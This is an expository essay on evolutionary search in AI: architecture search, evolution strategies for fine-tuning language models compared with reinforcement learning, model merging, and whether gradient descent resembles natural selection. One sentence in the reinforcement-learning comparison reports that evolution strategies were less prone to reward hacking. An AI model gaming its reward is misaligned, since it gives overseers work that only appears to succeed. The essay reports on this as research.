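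The *Primer* search covered about 25,000 candidates, starting from copies of the transformer. At 500 million parameters, the winner matched the quality of Google's T5 architecture with 4.2 times less compute, and the savings grew with the amount of training. Most of the benefit came from squaring the output of ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, and from adding a short convolution inside the attention layer. The other changes show why developers might distrust designs found on small models. One helped greatly at 35 million parameters but less in bigger models, another could not handle texts of varying length, and a third, which multiplied some numbers by −1.12, had no effect.

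Search had found a fourfold saving, so a lack of results does not by itself explain why the field moved on. Some of that saving, though, was also available from designs made by people. So and colleagues believed that squared ReLU captured the benefits of gated activation functions, which people had designed and many language models now use.

Experiments support the claims that random search does well in narrow spaces, that gradient-based search needs much less compute, and that a transformer's proportions matter little. No experiment shows how much these facts contributed to the decline. Companies may also have preferred to spend on larger models because they could predict the return, or been reluctant to try very different architectures because software and chips were built around the transformer. These explanations are plausible, but they are also conjecture.

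### Searching for learning rules

In 2020, a Google team including Real and So published AutoML-Zero, which extended evolution to Clune's second pillar, learning algorithms. Starting from empty programs, it used regularized evolution to build whole algorithms out of basic mathematical operations. On small image tasks, it rediscovered neural networks trained by backpropagation, so the best algorithms it found used gradient descent.

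Google's Lion, from 2023, is more practical. It is an optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. The search began with a version of Adam, the usual hand-designed choice, and people simplified the program that came out. Leaving out a term that shrinks the weights, each parameter $\theta$ changes by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g\big),$$

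where $g$ is the current gradient, $m$ is a running average of past gradients, and $\eta$ and $\beta_1$ are constants. Every parameter moves by the same amount, up or down. Lion takes less memory than Adam because it stores one running average instead of two, and it matched or beat Adam in many of its developers' tests. It has not become the standard for large language models, whose published recipes mostly use a version of Adam or the newer Muon, another hand-designed rule.

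The most impressive discovered rule came from gradient descent rather than evolution. In 2025 Google DeepMind published in *Nature* a reinforcement learning rule that a machine had found by training many agents in many environments. The outer loop adjusted the rule by working backwards through the agents' own learning. The rule outperformed hand-designed rules on the standard set of Atari games and worked well in environments that weren't used to discover it. This is good evidence for Clune's thesis but no evidence for evolutionary search.

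### Searching inside trained models

Architecture search has since returned in a form that modifies an already trained model, which avoids most of the computation needed to train candidates. Gu, Hu and colleagues at NVIDIA used this approach in *Jet-Nemotron* (2025) to make small language models faster. An ordinary attention layer compares every token with all the earlier ones, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier tokens, which is much faster on long texts but usually less accurate. A model can use both kinds of layer.

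The team froze the parts of a trained model between its attention layers. They then added a linear alternative beside each attention layer, trained the combined network by choosing randomly between the two, and searched for the best places to keep a few ordinary attention layers. Next, they compared existing kinds of linear attention, designed a better one, and searched over its dimensions for the most accurate version that ran equally fast. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rose by 5.3 points. The placement search contributed 3.0 points and the search over dimensions 1.8, compared with 0.7 for the new hand-designed layer. The resulting 2-billion-parameter model beat Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a harder version of the test and generated text 47 times as fast with long inputs.

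NVIDIA's Puzzle method works on much larger models. In *Extending Puzzle for Mixture-of-Experts Reasoning Models with Application to GPT-OSS Acceleration*, Bercovich, Ailon and colleagues (2026) applied it to gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. They listed less computationally demanding alternatives for each layer and scored each one by swapping it into the model alone. They then estimated each full architecture's quality by adding up these scores, which spared them from training or testing most combinations. A standard optimisation program picked the best combination that met their speed targets. The resulting model had 88 billion parameters and produced tokens 1.63 times as fast as the original on long texts. After further training, it was at least as accurate as the original on average.

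Gu and colleagues used beam search, which extends a few of the best partial solutions at a time, to place the ordinary attention layers in Jet-Nemotron. *DASH* (2026) makes similar choices by gradient descent in minutes on one GPU, and the resulting models retrieve information from long texts better than the released Jet-Nemotron models. Neither method is evolutionary, but evolutionary search is still used for small models. *LLMForge* (2026) uses NSGA-II, an evolutionary algorithm that balances several goals at once, to fit language models to the limits of small devices.

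### Language models as designers

A language model can propose architectures that nobody put in a search space. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ASI-Arch, a system that searches for better forms of linear attention. In each round, a language model receives one of the ten best designs so far, four others from the top 50, and relevant notes from about 100 research papers, then writes a new design as code. The system trains a 20-million-parameter version and calculates its fitness from its training error, benchmark scores and another language model's rating of the design.

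ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments, and 1,350 of the candidates beat DeltaNet, the design it started from. The team tested about 150 at a larger size and counted 105 as state of the art. They then trained five designs at 1.3 billion parameters each. The best averaged 0.97 points above DeltaNet on 14 tests, while Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison, averaged 0.34 points above DeltaNet.

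These gains are small, and all five designs trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used more memory. The comparison did not adjust for this, since it gave every model the same amount of text rather than the same compute. A language model classified the sources of the ideas in the 105 best designs, attributing 48.6% to the human literature, 44.8% to the system's earlier experiments and only 6.6% to original thinking. ASI-Arch clearly beat OpenEvolve, a general-purpose evolutionary system, when both had 120 attempts and the same language model. A test closer to Li and Talwalkar's would request the same number of new designs from that model without any selection.

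Later systems have widened the search and needed fewer trials. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends the approach to training data and training algorithms. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), a team of AI agents found a new design after evaluating 63 candidates. The design adds a second, simpler memory that absorbs part of each prediction error before the main memory learns from the rest. It beat three strong baselines in the search and remained effective at 1.3 billion parameters. AmoebaNet's search needed 20,000 candidates, so the agents' knowledge seems to be replacing much of the trial and error, although the two searches had very different tasks.

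### Do frontier models use searched architectures?

No current frontier model is known to have an architecture produced entirely by search, though the makers of the leading closed models publish too little to rule it out. Meena, which Google built on the Evolved Transformer, is probably the closest historical case, since it was among the most capable chatbots of 2020.

The influence of search is clearer in open models. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the report on an NVIDIA model with 31.6 billion parameters, lists squared ReLU among the model's components. NVIDIA has also used Puzzle to compress several models, including its own Nemotron 3 Super in *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026). Most of the compressed models' ability comes from the training of the originals. But as Bercovich and colleagues note, a developer can use the time saved by a faster architecture for longer reasoning, and so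 get more accurate answers.

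## Can evolution train the weights of a large model?

Evolution found the design of AmoebaNet, but gradient descent trained its weights. Evolution can in principle train weights too. The usual method, evolution strategies (ES), goes back to the 1960s, and in 2017 researchers at OpenAI used it to train networks that played Atari games and controlled simulated robots. Those networks were tiny by today's standards. Since 2025, several teams have used ES to fine-tune language models with billions of weights, which few people had expected to work.

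### How the update works

In its current form, ES does not pick a winner from its candidates. It repeats four steps:

1. Make $N$ copies of the model and add different random noise to the weights of each.
2. Score every copy on the task.
3. Standardise the scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation.
4. Move the original weights by the average of the noise, after multiplying each copy's noise by its standardised score.

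Suppose three copies solve 40, 50 and 60 problems. Their standardised scores are about −1.2, 0 and 1.2, so the model moves towards the third copy's noise and away from the first's, and the second has no effect. In symbols, if $\theta$ is the list of weights, $\varepsilon_i$ the noise for copy $i$, $Z_i$ its standardised score and $\alpha$ the step size, the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} Z_i\,\varepsilon_i .$$

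To see why this goes uphill, write $R(\theta)$ for the model's reward, such as the number of problems it solves. This number jumps whenever an answer flips from wrong to right, so it has no useful gradient. But the average reward of the noisy copies, $J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)]$, changes smoothly, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. If the noise is normally distributed, a copy $x=\theta+\sigma\varepsilon$ has a known probability density $p_\theta(x)$, and

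$$\nabla J(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\int R(x)\,p_\theta(x)\,dx=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)\big]=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\,\varepsilon\big].$$

The last step holds because $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(x)$ is $(x-\theta)/\sigma^2$ for a normal distribution, which equals $\varepsilon/\sigma$. Multiplying each copy's noise by its reward and averaging therefore estimates the gradient of $J$ without differentiating $R$. Subtracting the average reward makes the estimate less noisy, and dividing by the rewards' standard deviation only changes the length of the step.

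### Why it looks hopeless for large models

The estimate is very poor when there are few copies and many weights. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, split the update into a useful part along the gradient and a sideways part at right angles to it. When the reward is close to linear, the useful part has an average length of $\alpha$, however many copies there are. The sideways part has a length of about $\alpha\sqrt{(d-1)/N}$, where $d$ is the number of weights. The cosine of the angle between the update and the true gradient, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle, is therefore roughly

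$$\cos\phi\approx\sqrt{\frac{N}{N+d}} .$$

With 30 copies and a billion weights, the cosine is 0.00017, an angle of 89.99 degrees. Raising it to 0.5 would take about 330 million copies per update. Backpropagation computes the exact gradient for a batch of data with about as much compute as running the model three times.

### Why thirty copies can be enough

An update that is almost entirely sideways can still help if sideways movement does little harm. For a reward that curves gently downwards, and leaving out noise in the scores, the analysis by Dailey and colleagues gives an expected improvement per update of about

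$$\alpha\lVert g\rVert-\frac{\alpha^2}{2N}\operatorname{tr}(Q),$$

where $\lVert g\rVert$ is the steepness of the reward and $\operatorname{tr}(Q)$ adds up its downward curvature over all $d$ directions. The number of copies appears only in the penalty. Once there are enough copies to make the penalty small, more of them make the update a much better estimate of the gradient but hardly a better update. If the reward is almost flat in most directions, a few dozen may do.

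The team tested this on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learning small Sudoku puzzles. The improvement per update rose with the number of copies until there were about 30, then levelled off. At that point the model was moving about 15,000 units sideways for every unit forwards.

In the same runs, after the early stages, all 30 noisy copies usually scored worse than the model they came from, yet the model kept improving. In so many dimensions, all the random noise vectors have almost the same length, so the downward curvature lowers every copy's score by about the same amount. Subtracting the average score removes this shared loss and leaves the differences between copies, which still show the better directions. When the researchers used less noise, more copies beat the original, but training went much worse. Tiny changes to the weights flip individual answers erratically, and these flips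 hid the real differences between copies.

Taking a small step towards only the best copy also worked, but less well than averaging over all 30. So although ES came from evolutionary computing, here it has little in common with the survival of improved offspring and looks more like a very noisy form of gradient ascent.

Other researchers are less confident about small populations. *Hyper-ES* (2026) describes direct ES as ineffective and unstable on large language models, because random directions are nearly at right angles to the useful one. It proposes searching a much smaller space built from directions already known to reduce the error. Random directions are indeed nearly at right angles to the useful one, but that makes ES ineffective and unstable only if movement in the other directions does harm. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026)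 finds that the number of copies needed depends on the type of score. In earlier work, a single pair of copies was enough when the score was the model's prediction error, which is sensitive to every small change. If the score is only right or wrong, most pairs tie and training stalls. Standardising the scores makes very small populations worse, because two unequal scores always become +1 and −1, however small the difference.

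### Does it beat reinforcement learning?

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claims for ES. The team, which is at Cognizant AI Lab and overlaps with Dailey's, used 30 copies to fine-tune all the weights of seven Qwen and Llama models with between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on Countdown, a task in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can make 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50.

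ES did better than two standard reinforcement learning methods, GRPO and PPO, on all seven models. GRPO has the model attempt each problem several times and makes the better-than-average attempts more likely. PPO, an older method, also trains a second network to predict the reward. On Qwen2.5-3B, ES reached 60.5%, PPO reached 20.1%, and the best result from a simple implementation of GRPO was 32.5%. GRPO reached 37.8% with VERL, a more widely used software library, and a variant called Dr. GRPO reached 43.8%.

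The size of the gap therefore depends on how well the competing method is set up. All the methods evaluated the same number of attempts, but the team tried only four combinations of settings for PPO and the simple GRPO, and ran the VERL versions on their default settings. ES used the same settings for every model, which suggests that it is easy to tune.

An independent group at Berkeley repeated part of the comparison. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the Cognizant team's ES code and the VERL version of GRPO. Two of their Countdown results can be set beside the originals:

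| Model | Experiment by | ES | GRPO (VERL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qiu and colleagues | 37.3% | 27.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Abdi and colleagues | 53.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Qiu and colleagues | 16.8% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Abdi and colleagues | 15.2% | 37.6% |

The Berkeley figures are the best scores reached during training, so they overstate the performance of both methods. Even so, the original GRPO runs were probably far from the best that GRPO can do. In the Llama rows, ES scored about the same in both experiments, but GRPO scored more than twice as high in the Berkeley experiment as in the original. Across two models and four tasks, GRPO won seven of the eight Berkeley comparisons, mostly by three or four points.

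Mathematics is a fairer test of the original claim, because Qiu and colleagues compared ES with models that other teams had carefully trained by reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the starting model scored 53.0%. Three checkpoints from ES training scored between 76.6% and 80.6%, and the three reinforcement learning models scored between 78.0% and 80.6%. One of the reinforcement learning models was trained on different data, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that a very plain version of ES can come close to well-tuned reinforcement learning on this kind of problem.

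Rough parity would still be useful. ES takes much less memory because it never runs backpropagation, so it doesn't have to store gradients or the intermediate results needed to compute them. It doesn't have to store the noise either, since a computer can regenerate it from the number that seeded its random generator. Machines need to exchange only these seeds and the scores, whereas gradient-based training sends huge lists of numbers between chips. Qiu and colleagues also report that ES was less prone to reward hacking.

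### The cost of moving sideways

Moving the weights in directions that don't affect Countdown may still affect other tasks. Abdi and colleagues checked this by measuring Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, while training it on Countdown. With ES, the model's Countdown performance had nearly levelled off after about 200 updates, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed steady.

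After 500 updates, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far as GRPO had. ES changed nearly all of them, while GRPO left about 95% almost unchanged. We would expect ES's changes to be this large and widespread given the sideways movement. Dailey and colleagues report that other researchers have found that the total drift matches a random walk to within a few percent. At the settings used for Countdown, such a walk would move a typical weight about 0.002 from its starting value in 500 updates.

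The drift grows with the square root of the number of updates and shrinks with the square root of the number of copies, so a developer could limit it by using many more copies or stopping early. But the evidence on forgetting comes from one small model and one test of its earlier abilities, and another experiment suggests the opposite. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model to give shorter answers, ES and GRPO reached almost the same reward, 0.919 and 0.911, but by a standard measure the ES model's answers diverged from the original model's only about half as much as the GRPO model's did. Large changes to the weights do not always mean large changes in behaviour. However, frontier developers train one model on many skills over long runs, and steady damage to skills that aren't currently being scored would be a serious problem for them.

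### Making large populations affordable

Ordinary ES is slow with large populations because every copy of the model has its own weights. Graphics chips are fastest when many inputs share one set of weights, since they can then fetch each weight from memory once and use it many times.

Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, avoid this with a method called EGGROLL. Language models keep most of their weights in large tables called matrices. Instead of drawing a separate random number for every entry, EGGROLL draws a short column and a short row and multiplies them together to fill the matrix. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, this takes 8,192 random numbers rather than 16.8 million. If $W$ is the shared matrix, $a$ and $b$ the two random lists and $x$ the input, then

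$$(W+\sigma ab^{\top})x = Wx+\sigma a\,(b^{\top}x).$$

The chip can compute $Wx$, the slow part, for all the copies together, and then add a quick correction for each one. With large populations of billion-parameter models, this made training about a hundred times faster, reaching up to 91% of the speed of running the model. The noise in each copy is very restricted, but the sum over many copies is not, so the update can still change the matrix in any way.

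Sarkar and colleagues found EGGROLL competitive with GRPO on reasoning tasks. In one Countdown comparison, a single chip could generate 1,024 answers at a time with EGGROLL but only 64 with GRPO. The model was RWKV-7, which needs a fixed amount of memory no matter how long its answer is. This makes it easier to run large populations, so an ordinary transformer would probably gain less.

In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculated how much error this crude noise adds. For a matrix 4,096 wide, it increases the random error of ordinary ES by only 0.098%. Nearly all of the error still comes from the number of weights. The noise also introduces a bias, because the update formula assumes normally distributed noise and a row multiplied by a column isn't normally distributed. Kaya and Hashemi constructed a reward on which this bias pushes the model away from the best solution. The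 bias disappears when the reward is quadratic, and shrinks as the noise gets smaller. In their language model experiments, less restricted noise gave no consistent benefit and took 12% to 25% longer per update.

Kaya and Hashemi's own improvement to EGGROLL needs fewer evaluations per update. EGGROLL tests every noise pattern twice, once added and once subtracted, while their method tests it once and compares the score with the average of the other copies. In the same running time, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 65.9% to 80.0%. The difference mostly vanished when both methods used the same number of evaluations, so most of the gain came from fitting more updates into the time. They did not compare their method with reinforcement learning.

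### Training from scratch

All the fine-tuning experiments started from models that gradient descent had already trained. In their most ambitious experiment, Sarkar and colleagues instead trained a language model from random weights, using only 8-bit whole numbers, which take little memory but are awkward for backpropagation. With a population of 1,048,576, the model reached a test error of 3.40 bits per byte, the average amount of information needed to correct its prediction of each character. A transformer trained by backpropagation on ordinary decimal numbers reached 3.58.

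Training such a network at all was an achievement, but it does not show that evolution beats normal pretraining. The network had six layers, each 256 units wide, which probably means a few million weights. The transformer used plain stochastic gradient descent, which trains transformers much less well than Adam does. Both results were also poor, given that the file compressor gzip gets ordinary English text down to about 3 bits per byte and good language models need less than 1.

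Scaling up would be hard too. A million copies of a network with 5 million weights would give an estimate whose cosine with the gradient was about 0.4. With a billion weights, the cosine would be 0.03. Fine-tuning has succeeded despite small cosines, but nobody has shown that pretraining can too, and Sarkar and colleagues found that pretraining needed large populations.

ES did worse than an approximate gradient even on a small network that backpropagation cannot handle properly. *Gradient-Free Training of Spiking Neural Networks via Low-Rank Evolution Strategies* (Patankar and Gowda, 2026) tested EGGROLL on a network whose units either fire or stay silent, so their outputs have no useful gradient. It learned to recognise handwritten digits with 79.2% accuracy, while backpropagation with a smooth stand-in for the firing rule reached 94.0%. The ES runs lasted only 100 rounds on one gaming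 graphics card and might have improved with more.

### Did pretraining do the hard part?

Perhaps ES can fine-tune a large model because gradient descent has already brought it close to many good solutions. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this idea with a much cruder method. They made thousands of copies of a pretrained model, added random noise to each, kept the 50 that did best on training problems, and answered new problems by a vote among those 50. They ran only one round, so they never added more noise to the best copies to improve them further.

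With equal training compute, this method mostly matched or beat PPO, GRPO and ES. It raised a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on GSM8K from 79.8% to 87.1%. The proportion of random changes that helped rose steadily as model size increased from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Most of the helpful changes improved one task while harming others. The method did not improve a small GPT-2 model, and accuracy stayed near zero when it started from untrained weights.

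A toy experiment suggests that the nearby solutions come from pretraining on varied data. Gan and Isola trained small networks to continue curves such as waves and straight lines, then added noise to the weights. Without pretraining, the noise hardly changed what a network did. After pretraining on many kinds of curve, different noise produced different sensible continuations, and some of them fitted the test curve well.

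The results somewhat overstate how well the method compares with GRPO, because it uses fifty votes and a model trained with GRPO normally gives a single answer. GRPO, PPO and ES also improved when they were allowed to vote. Much of the apparent learning was also superficial. For one model on GSM8K, 19.0 points of the gain came from putting answers in the required format and 12.3 from solving problems that the original model got wrong. Formatting also accounted for part of GRPO's gains. ES can match reinforcement learning on such tests partly because the model doesn't have to learn very much to improve its score.

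Small populations can also work without pretraining on an easy problem. Dailey and colleagues used only 16 copies to train a 60,000-parameter network from random weights to recognise handwritten digits. Again, the network improved even though nearly all of its noisy copies were worse than it was. For language models, the evidence fits the view that most of the ability comes from gradient descent. Thirty copies are enough after pretraining, while the one attempt without it used up to a million copies and produced a very weak model.

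Reinforcement learning of language models depends on pretraining in the same way, so that dependence is no reason to prefer it to ES. The more important question for frontier models is how far each method can go beyond the skills that are easy to reach after pretraining. Gan and Isola found that the performance of random guessing levelled off with more guesses and larger models, and they suspect that further progress needs a more structured search. ES can go further because it can take many steps. Qiu and colleagues used it to raise a 14-billion-parameter model from 0.2% to 29.5% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI. They did not report a reinforcement learning result on the same puzzles, and no published comparison of the two methods covers the long tasks, such as extended software work, on which developers now train their best models.

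### Populations of trained models

Evolution can also help train large models without replacing gradient descent. In population-based training, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, several copies of a model learn in parallel by gradient descent with different settings, such as the step size. Every so often, the method replaces the weights and settings of a copy that is doing badly with those of one that is doing well, then changes the settings slightly at random. This finds good settings within a single round of training and can change them as training goes on. DeepMind used it to train 30 agents to play a capture-the-flag video game.

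The method suits small models much better than frontier pretraining, where running even ten copies would multiply an enormous cost. It also favors short-term gains. Reducing the step size usually improves a model's score immediately, so copies that reduce it too early tend to be selected, even if they would have scored worse by the end of training. Developers of large models more often choose settings on small models and extrapolate, as the K2-Horizon team did.

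Evolutionary merging combines models that have already been trained. Models fine-tuned from the same base model often still work when their weights are mixed, but the best proportions are hard to guess and may differ from layer to layer. In work published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025, Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI used an evolutionary algorithm to choose the proportions for merging a Japanese language model with two English models trained for mathematics. The merged model solved 52% of a set of mathematics problems in Japanese, while the best of the three source models solved 30%.

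This search is far easier than training by ES because it adjusts a modest number of mixing proportions rather than billions of weights. It also takes little computing power, since each trial only requires mixing the models and testing the result. But it can only combine what the original models already know, all of which they learned through gradient descent.

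## Is gradient descent itself a form of Darwinian selection?

Evolution strategies began as an imitation of evolution, but on large models they behave much like noisy gradient ascent. Conversely, some researchers describe gradient descent as a kind of natural selection. If they are right, biological evolution might help predict how trained models will behave. Several well-known warnings about AI rely on that idea.

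### What selection requires

The usual test for Darwinian selection comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. It requires that individuals vary, that offspring resemble their parents, and that some variants leave more offspring than others. *Natural Selection*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this a "capacious" notion of selection because it covers one whole cycle of Darwin's process. Adaptation builds up when the cycle repeats.

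Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, shows that for natural selection to cause evolution, a trait must be heritable, but the reproductive advantage it brings need not be. For example, if tall people have more children and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height then stops affecting how many children people have.

The test doesn't require DNA, so a training run could pass it in principle. The obvious candidates for the individuals are the successive versions of the model. Each version closely resembles the one before, which is a kind of heredity. But only one version exists at a time, so no version can out-reproduce another.

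Each step of stochastic gradient descent uses a different random sample of data, so the direction in which it pushes the weights varies slightly. The training program does not select among these variations, because it takes every step, whatever its effect, instead of comparing several and keeping the best. The randomness also differs from mutation. If two weights affect the error in the same way on every example, plain stochastic gradient descent always moves them together, while independent mutations would move them separately.

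On a plain reading, then, gradient descent fails the test. The comparison survives because some of the equations match.

### Selection and learning can share the same arithmetic

The Price equation, named after the population geneticist George Price, splits the change in a population's average trait into two parts:

$$\Delta\bar z=\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)+\mathbb{E}(w\,\Delta z).$$

Here $z$ is an individual's trait, $w$ is its fitness relative to the average, and $\Delta z$ is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring. The first term measures selection, and the second covers changes in transmission, such as mutation.

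Suppose half of a population is type A, with a fitness of 1.2, and half is type B, with a fitness of 0.8. If offspring are exactly like their parents, A's share rises to 0.5 × 1.2, or 60%, and B's falls to 40%. To get this from the equation, let $z$ be 1 for A and 0 for B. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.1, which is the ten-percentage-point rise in A's share. The second term is zero because offspring have the same $z$ as their parents.

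When selection acts continuously, the replicator equation describes it. If $x_i$ is the share of type $i$, $f_i$ its fitness and $\bar f$ the average fitness, then

$$\dot x_i=x_i\,(f_i-\bar f).$$

Suppose a reinforcement learning agent chooses between action A, with a reward of 1, and action B, with a reward of 0. It stores a number called a logit for each action, and the softmax function makes each action's probability proportional to $e$ raised to its logit. A policy gradient method changes the logits in the direction that most increases the expected reward. The *natural* policy gradient measures the length of a step by how much the probabilities change, instead of how much the logits do. For this agent, the natural policy gradient update adds to each logit the step size times the action's advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward.

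If both actions start at 50%, their advantages are 0.5 and −0.5. A step size of ln 1.5, or about 0.41, increases the gap between their logits by ln 1.5. A becomes 1.5 times as likely as B, so the probabilities become 60% and 40%, the same as in the population.

The ordinary policy gradient matches the replicator equation less closely. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, show that it also multiplies each logit's change by the action's current probability, so the probability of a good but rarely taken action rises slowly. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) reports the same pattern for a mixture of policies, where plain gradient ascent comes close to the replicator equation and natural gradient ascent reproduces it.

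The table extends the example to a case where the better option starts out rare. It also includes a pretraining step, in which the model trains on data in which A is correct.

| Process | A's share after one step, starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Selection, if A leaves 1.5 times as many copies as B | 60.0% | 1.49% |
| Natural policy gradient | 60.0% | 1.49% |
| Ordinary policy gradient | 55.1% | 1.01% |
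| Pretraining step | 60.0% | 2.20% |

The pretraining step matches selection at 50% only by coincidence. A rare type can spread only through copies of its few members, and a rare action can earn rewards only when the agent tries it. In pretraining, the right answer comes from the data, so the update can raise its probability no matter how rarely the model would have produced it. Pretraining, which uses most of the compute, therefore doesn't follow the arithmetic of selection, at least for the model's outputs.

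The extra factor in the ordinary policy gradient can slow learning in practice. Hennes and colleagues had an agent play matching pennies, where it wins by choosing the same side of a coin as its opponent. The agent could also forfeit, which always lost. The opponent chose heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails after that. With the ordinary policy gradient, the agent adapted so slowly to the switch that its shortfall, compared with choosing tails throughout, grew in proportion to the length of the game. With Hedge, an algorithm equivalent to a step-by-step version of the replicator equation, the shortfall stayed constant. The team then removed the extra factor by changing one line of the policy gradient algorithm, and the new version learned faster in three small card games, two of them forms of poker.

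### What takes the place of the learning rate?

Biologists have an equation for evolving traits that looks even more like gradient descent. Lande's equation gives the change in a population's average traits over one generation. Beside it is the gradient descent step for a model with weights $\theta$, error $L$ and learning rate $\eta$:

$$\Delta\bar z=G\beta,\qquad \Delta\theta=\eta\,(-\nabla L).$$

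The selection gradient $\beta$ measures how steeply fitness rises with each trait, just as $-\nabla L$ measures how steeply the error falls with each weight. $G$, a table of the traits' genetic variances and covariances, takes the place of the learning rate.

Suppose selection favours longer legs and does not act on ear length, so that $\beta=(1,0)$ in suitable units. If both traits have a genetic variance of 0.4 and their covariance is 0.3, legs lengthen by 0.4 and ears by 0.3, because many genes that lengthen legs also lengthen ears. Gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.4 would change only the legs. If a population had no genetic variation in leg length, its legs would not change, however useful longer legs would be.

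The two equations can coincide. If a population of models is scattered around $\theta$ with a small variance $\sigma^2$ in every weight, and fitness is proportional to $e^{-sL}$, where $s$ sets the strength of selection, then under Lande's equation selection moves the average by approximately $-s\sigma^2\nabla L$. This is gradient descent with a learning rate of $s\sigma^2$. Backpropagation calculates how the error would change if each weight were slightly different, so it obtains the result of selection among nearby variants without creating them.

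Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, builds a general scheme on this likeness. He derives from the Price equation

$$\Delta\theta=Mf+b+\xi,$$

where $f$ is a force that improves performance, $M$ rescales it in each direction, $b$ is a bias such as momentum, and $\xi$ is noise. In natural selection $M$ is the covariance of the traits. In gradient descent it is the same learning rate for every weight, and in Adam it depends on the size of each weight's past gradients. Strong selection uses up the variation it acts on and so slows itself down, whereas engineers can choose $M$ freely.

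Frank's law is useful for comparing algorithms, but it is not evidence that gradient descent is Darwinian. Frank describes it as a way of dividing up change, not as a hypothesis that an experiment could test. Bayes' rule also fits the law, with the likelihood of the data as fitness, though few people would call Bayes' rule a Darwinian process.

Frank moves from populations to a single model by letting the population's spread shrink. The covariance shrinks too, so something else, such as a learning rate, has to replace it. Applied literally to one model, the Price equation has a selection term of zero, because the model's relative fitness is always 1. All the learning then falls in the second term, along with mutation and the other changes between parent and offspring.

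### Mutation as approximate gradient descent

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, start from a process that involves selection. They mutate a network by adding a small random number to each weight, then compare the mutant's error with the original's. In the strict version, the mutant replaces the original only if its error is no higher. In the looser version, a mutant whose error is higher by $\Delta L$ can still replace the original, with probability $e^{-b\Delta L}$, where a larger $b$ makes selection stricter.

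When the mutations are very small, the average path of many separate runs of the looser version is

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\frac{b\sigma^2}{2}\nabla L,$$

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of $b\sigma^2/2$. The strict version also moves downhill on average, but the length of its steps doesn't depend on the steepness of the slope. Whitelam and colleagues tested this version on a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters that was learning to reproduce a sine curve. The average of 100 runs was almost the same network, weight for weight, as the one gradient descent produced.

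Any single run is much noisier. In the strict version, a step moves the network downhill by about $0.4\sigma$ on average, while the random part of the movement is typically about $\sigma\sqrt{N/2}$ for a network with $N$ weights. Here that is $61\sigma$, roughly 150 times as far. The match also fails when mutations are large, and Whitelam and colleagues do not extend it to methods that change a network's structure or let members of a population interact. Biological evolution differs even more from gradient descent, because animals recombine their genes and their fitness depends on what other animals do.

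The result shows that a simple kind of selection can carry out gradient descent, but not that gradient descent involves selection. Two different methods can give nearly the same answer. For example, someone can find the average roll of a die by rolling it a thousand times, or without rolling it at all, by adding up the faces and dividing by six.

### Where the two processes differ

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares rely heavily on the comparison with evolution in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they set out its limits in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), published on the book's website. They argue that the most important known difference is how much information each process can absorb. All the information natural selection accumulated about building a human had to fit into about 750 megabytes of DNA, much of it repetitive, and each generation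 could add only a handful of bits. Gradient descent computes a separate adjustment for each of billions of weights with every new batch of text.

Gradient descent also assigns credit more precisely than natural selection. Selection acts on whole organisms, so a useless gene can spread because it sits beside a useful one, and a useful mutation can vanish because its first carrier was unlucky. Backpropagation calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. Mutations also arise whether or not they help, whereas the gradient points towards improvement. Lewontin's conditions do not require variation to be blind, so directed change alone would not disqualify gradient descent as Darwinian selection. The lack of competing variants is a bigger obstacle.

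Evolution also has the advantage that it can try different ways of constructing an organism, while gradient descent adjusts numbers within a fixed structure, as Yudkowsky and Soares note. People or an outer-loop search must therefore supply the architecture.

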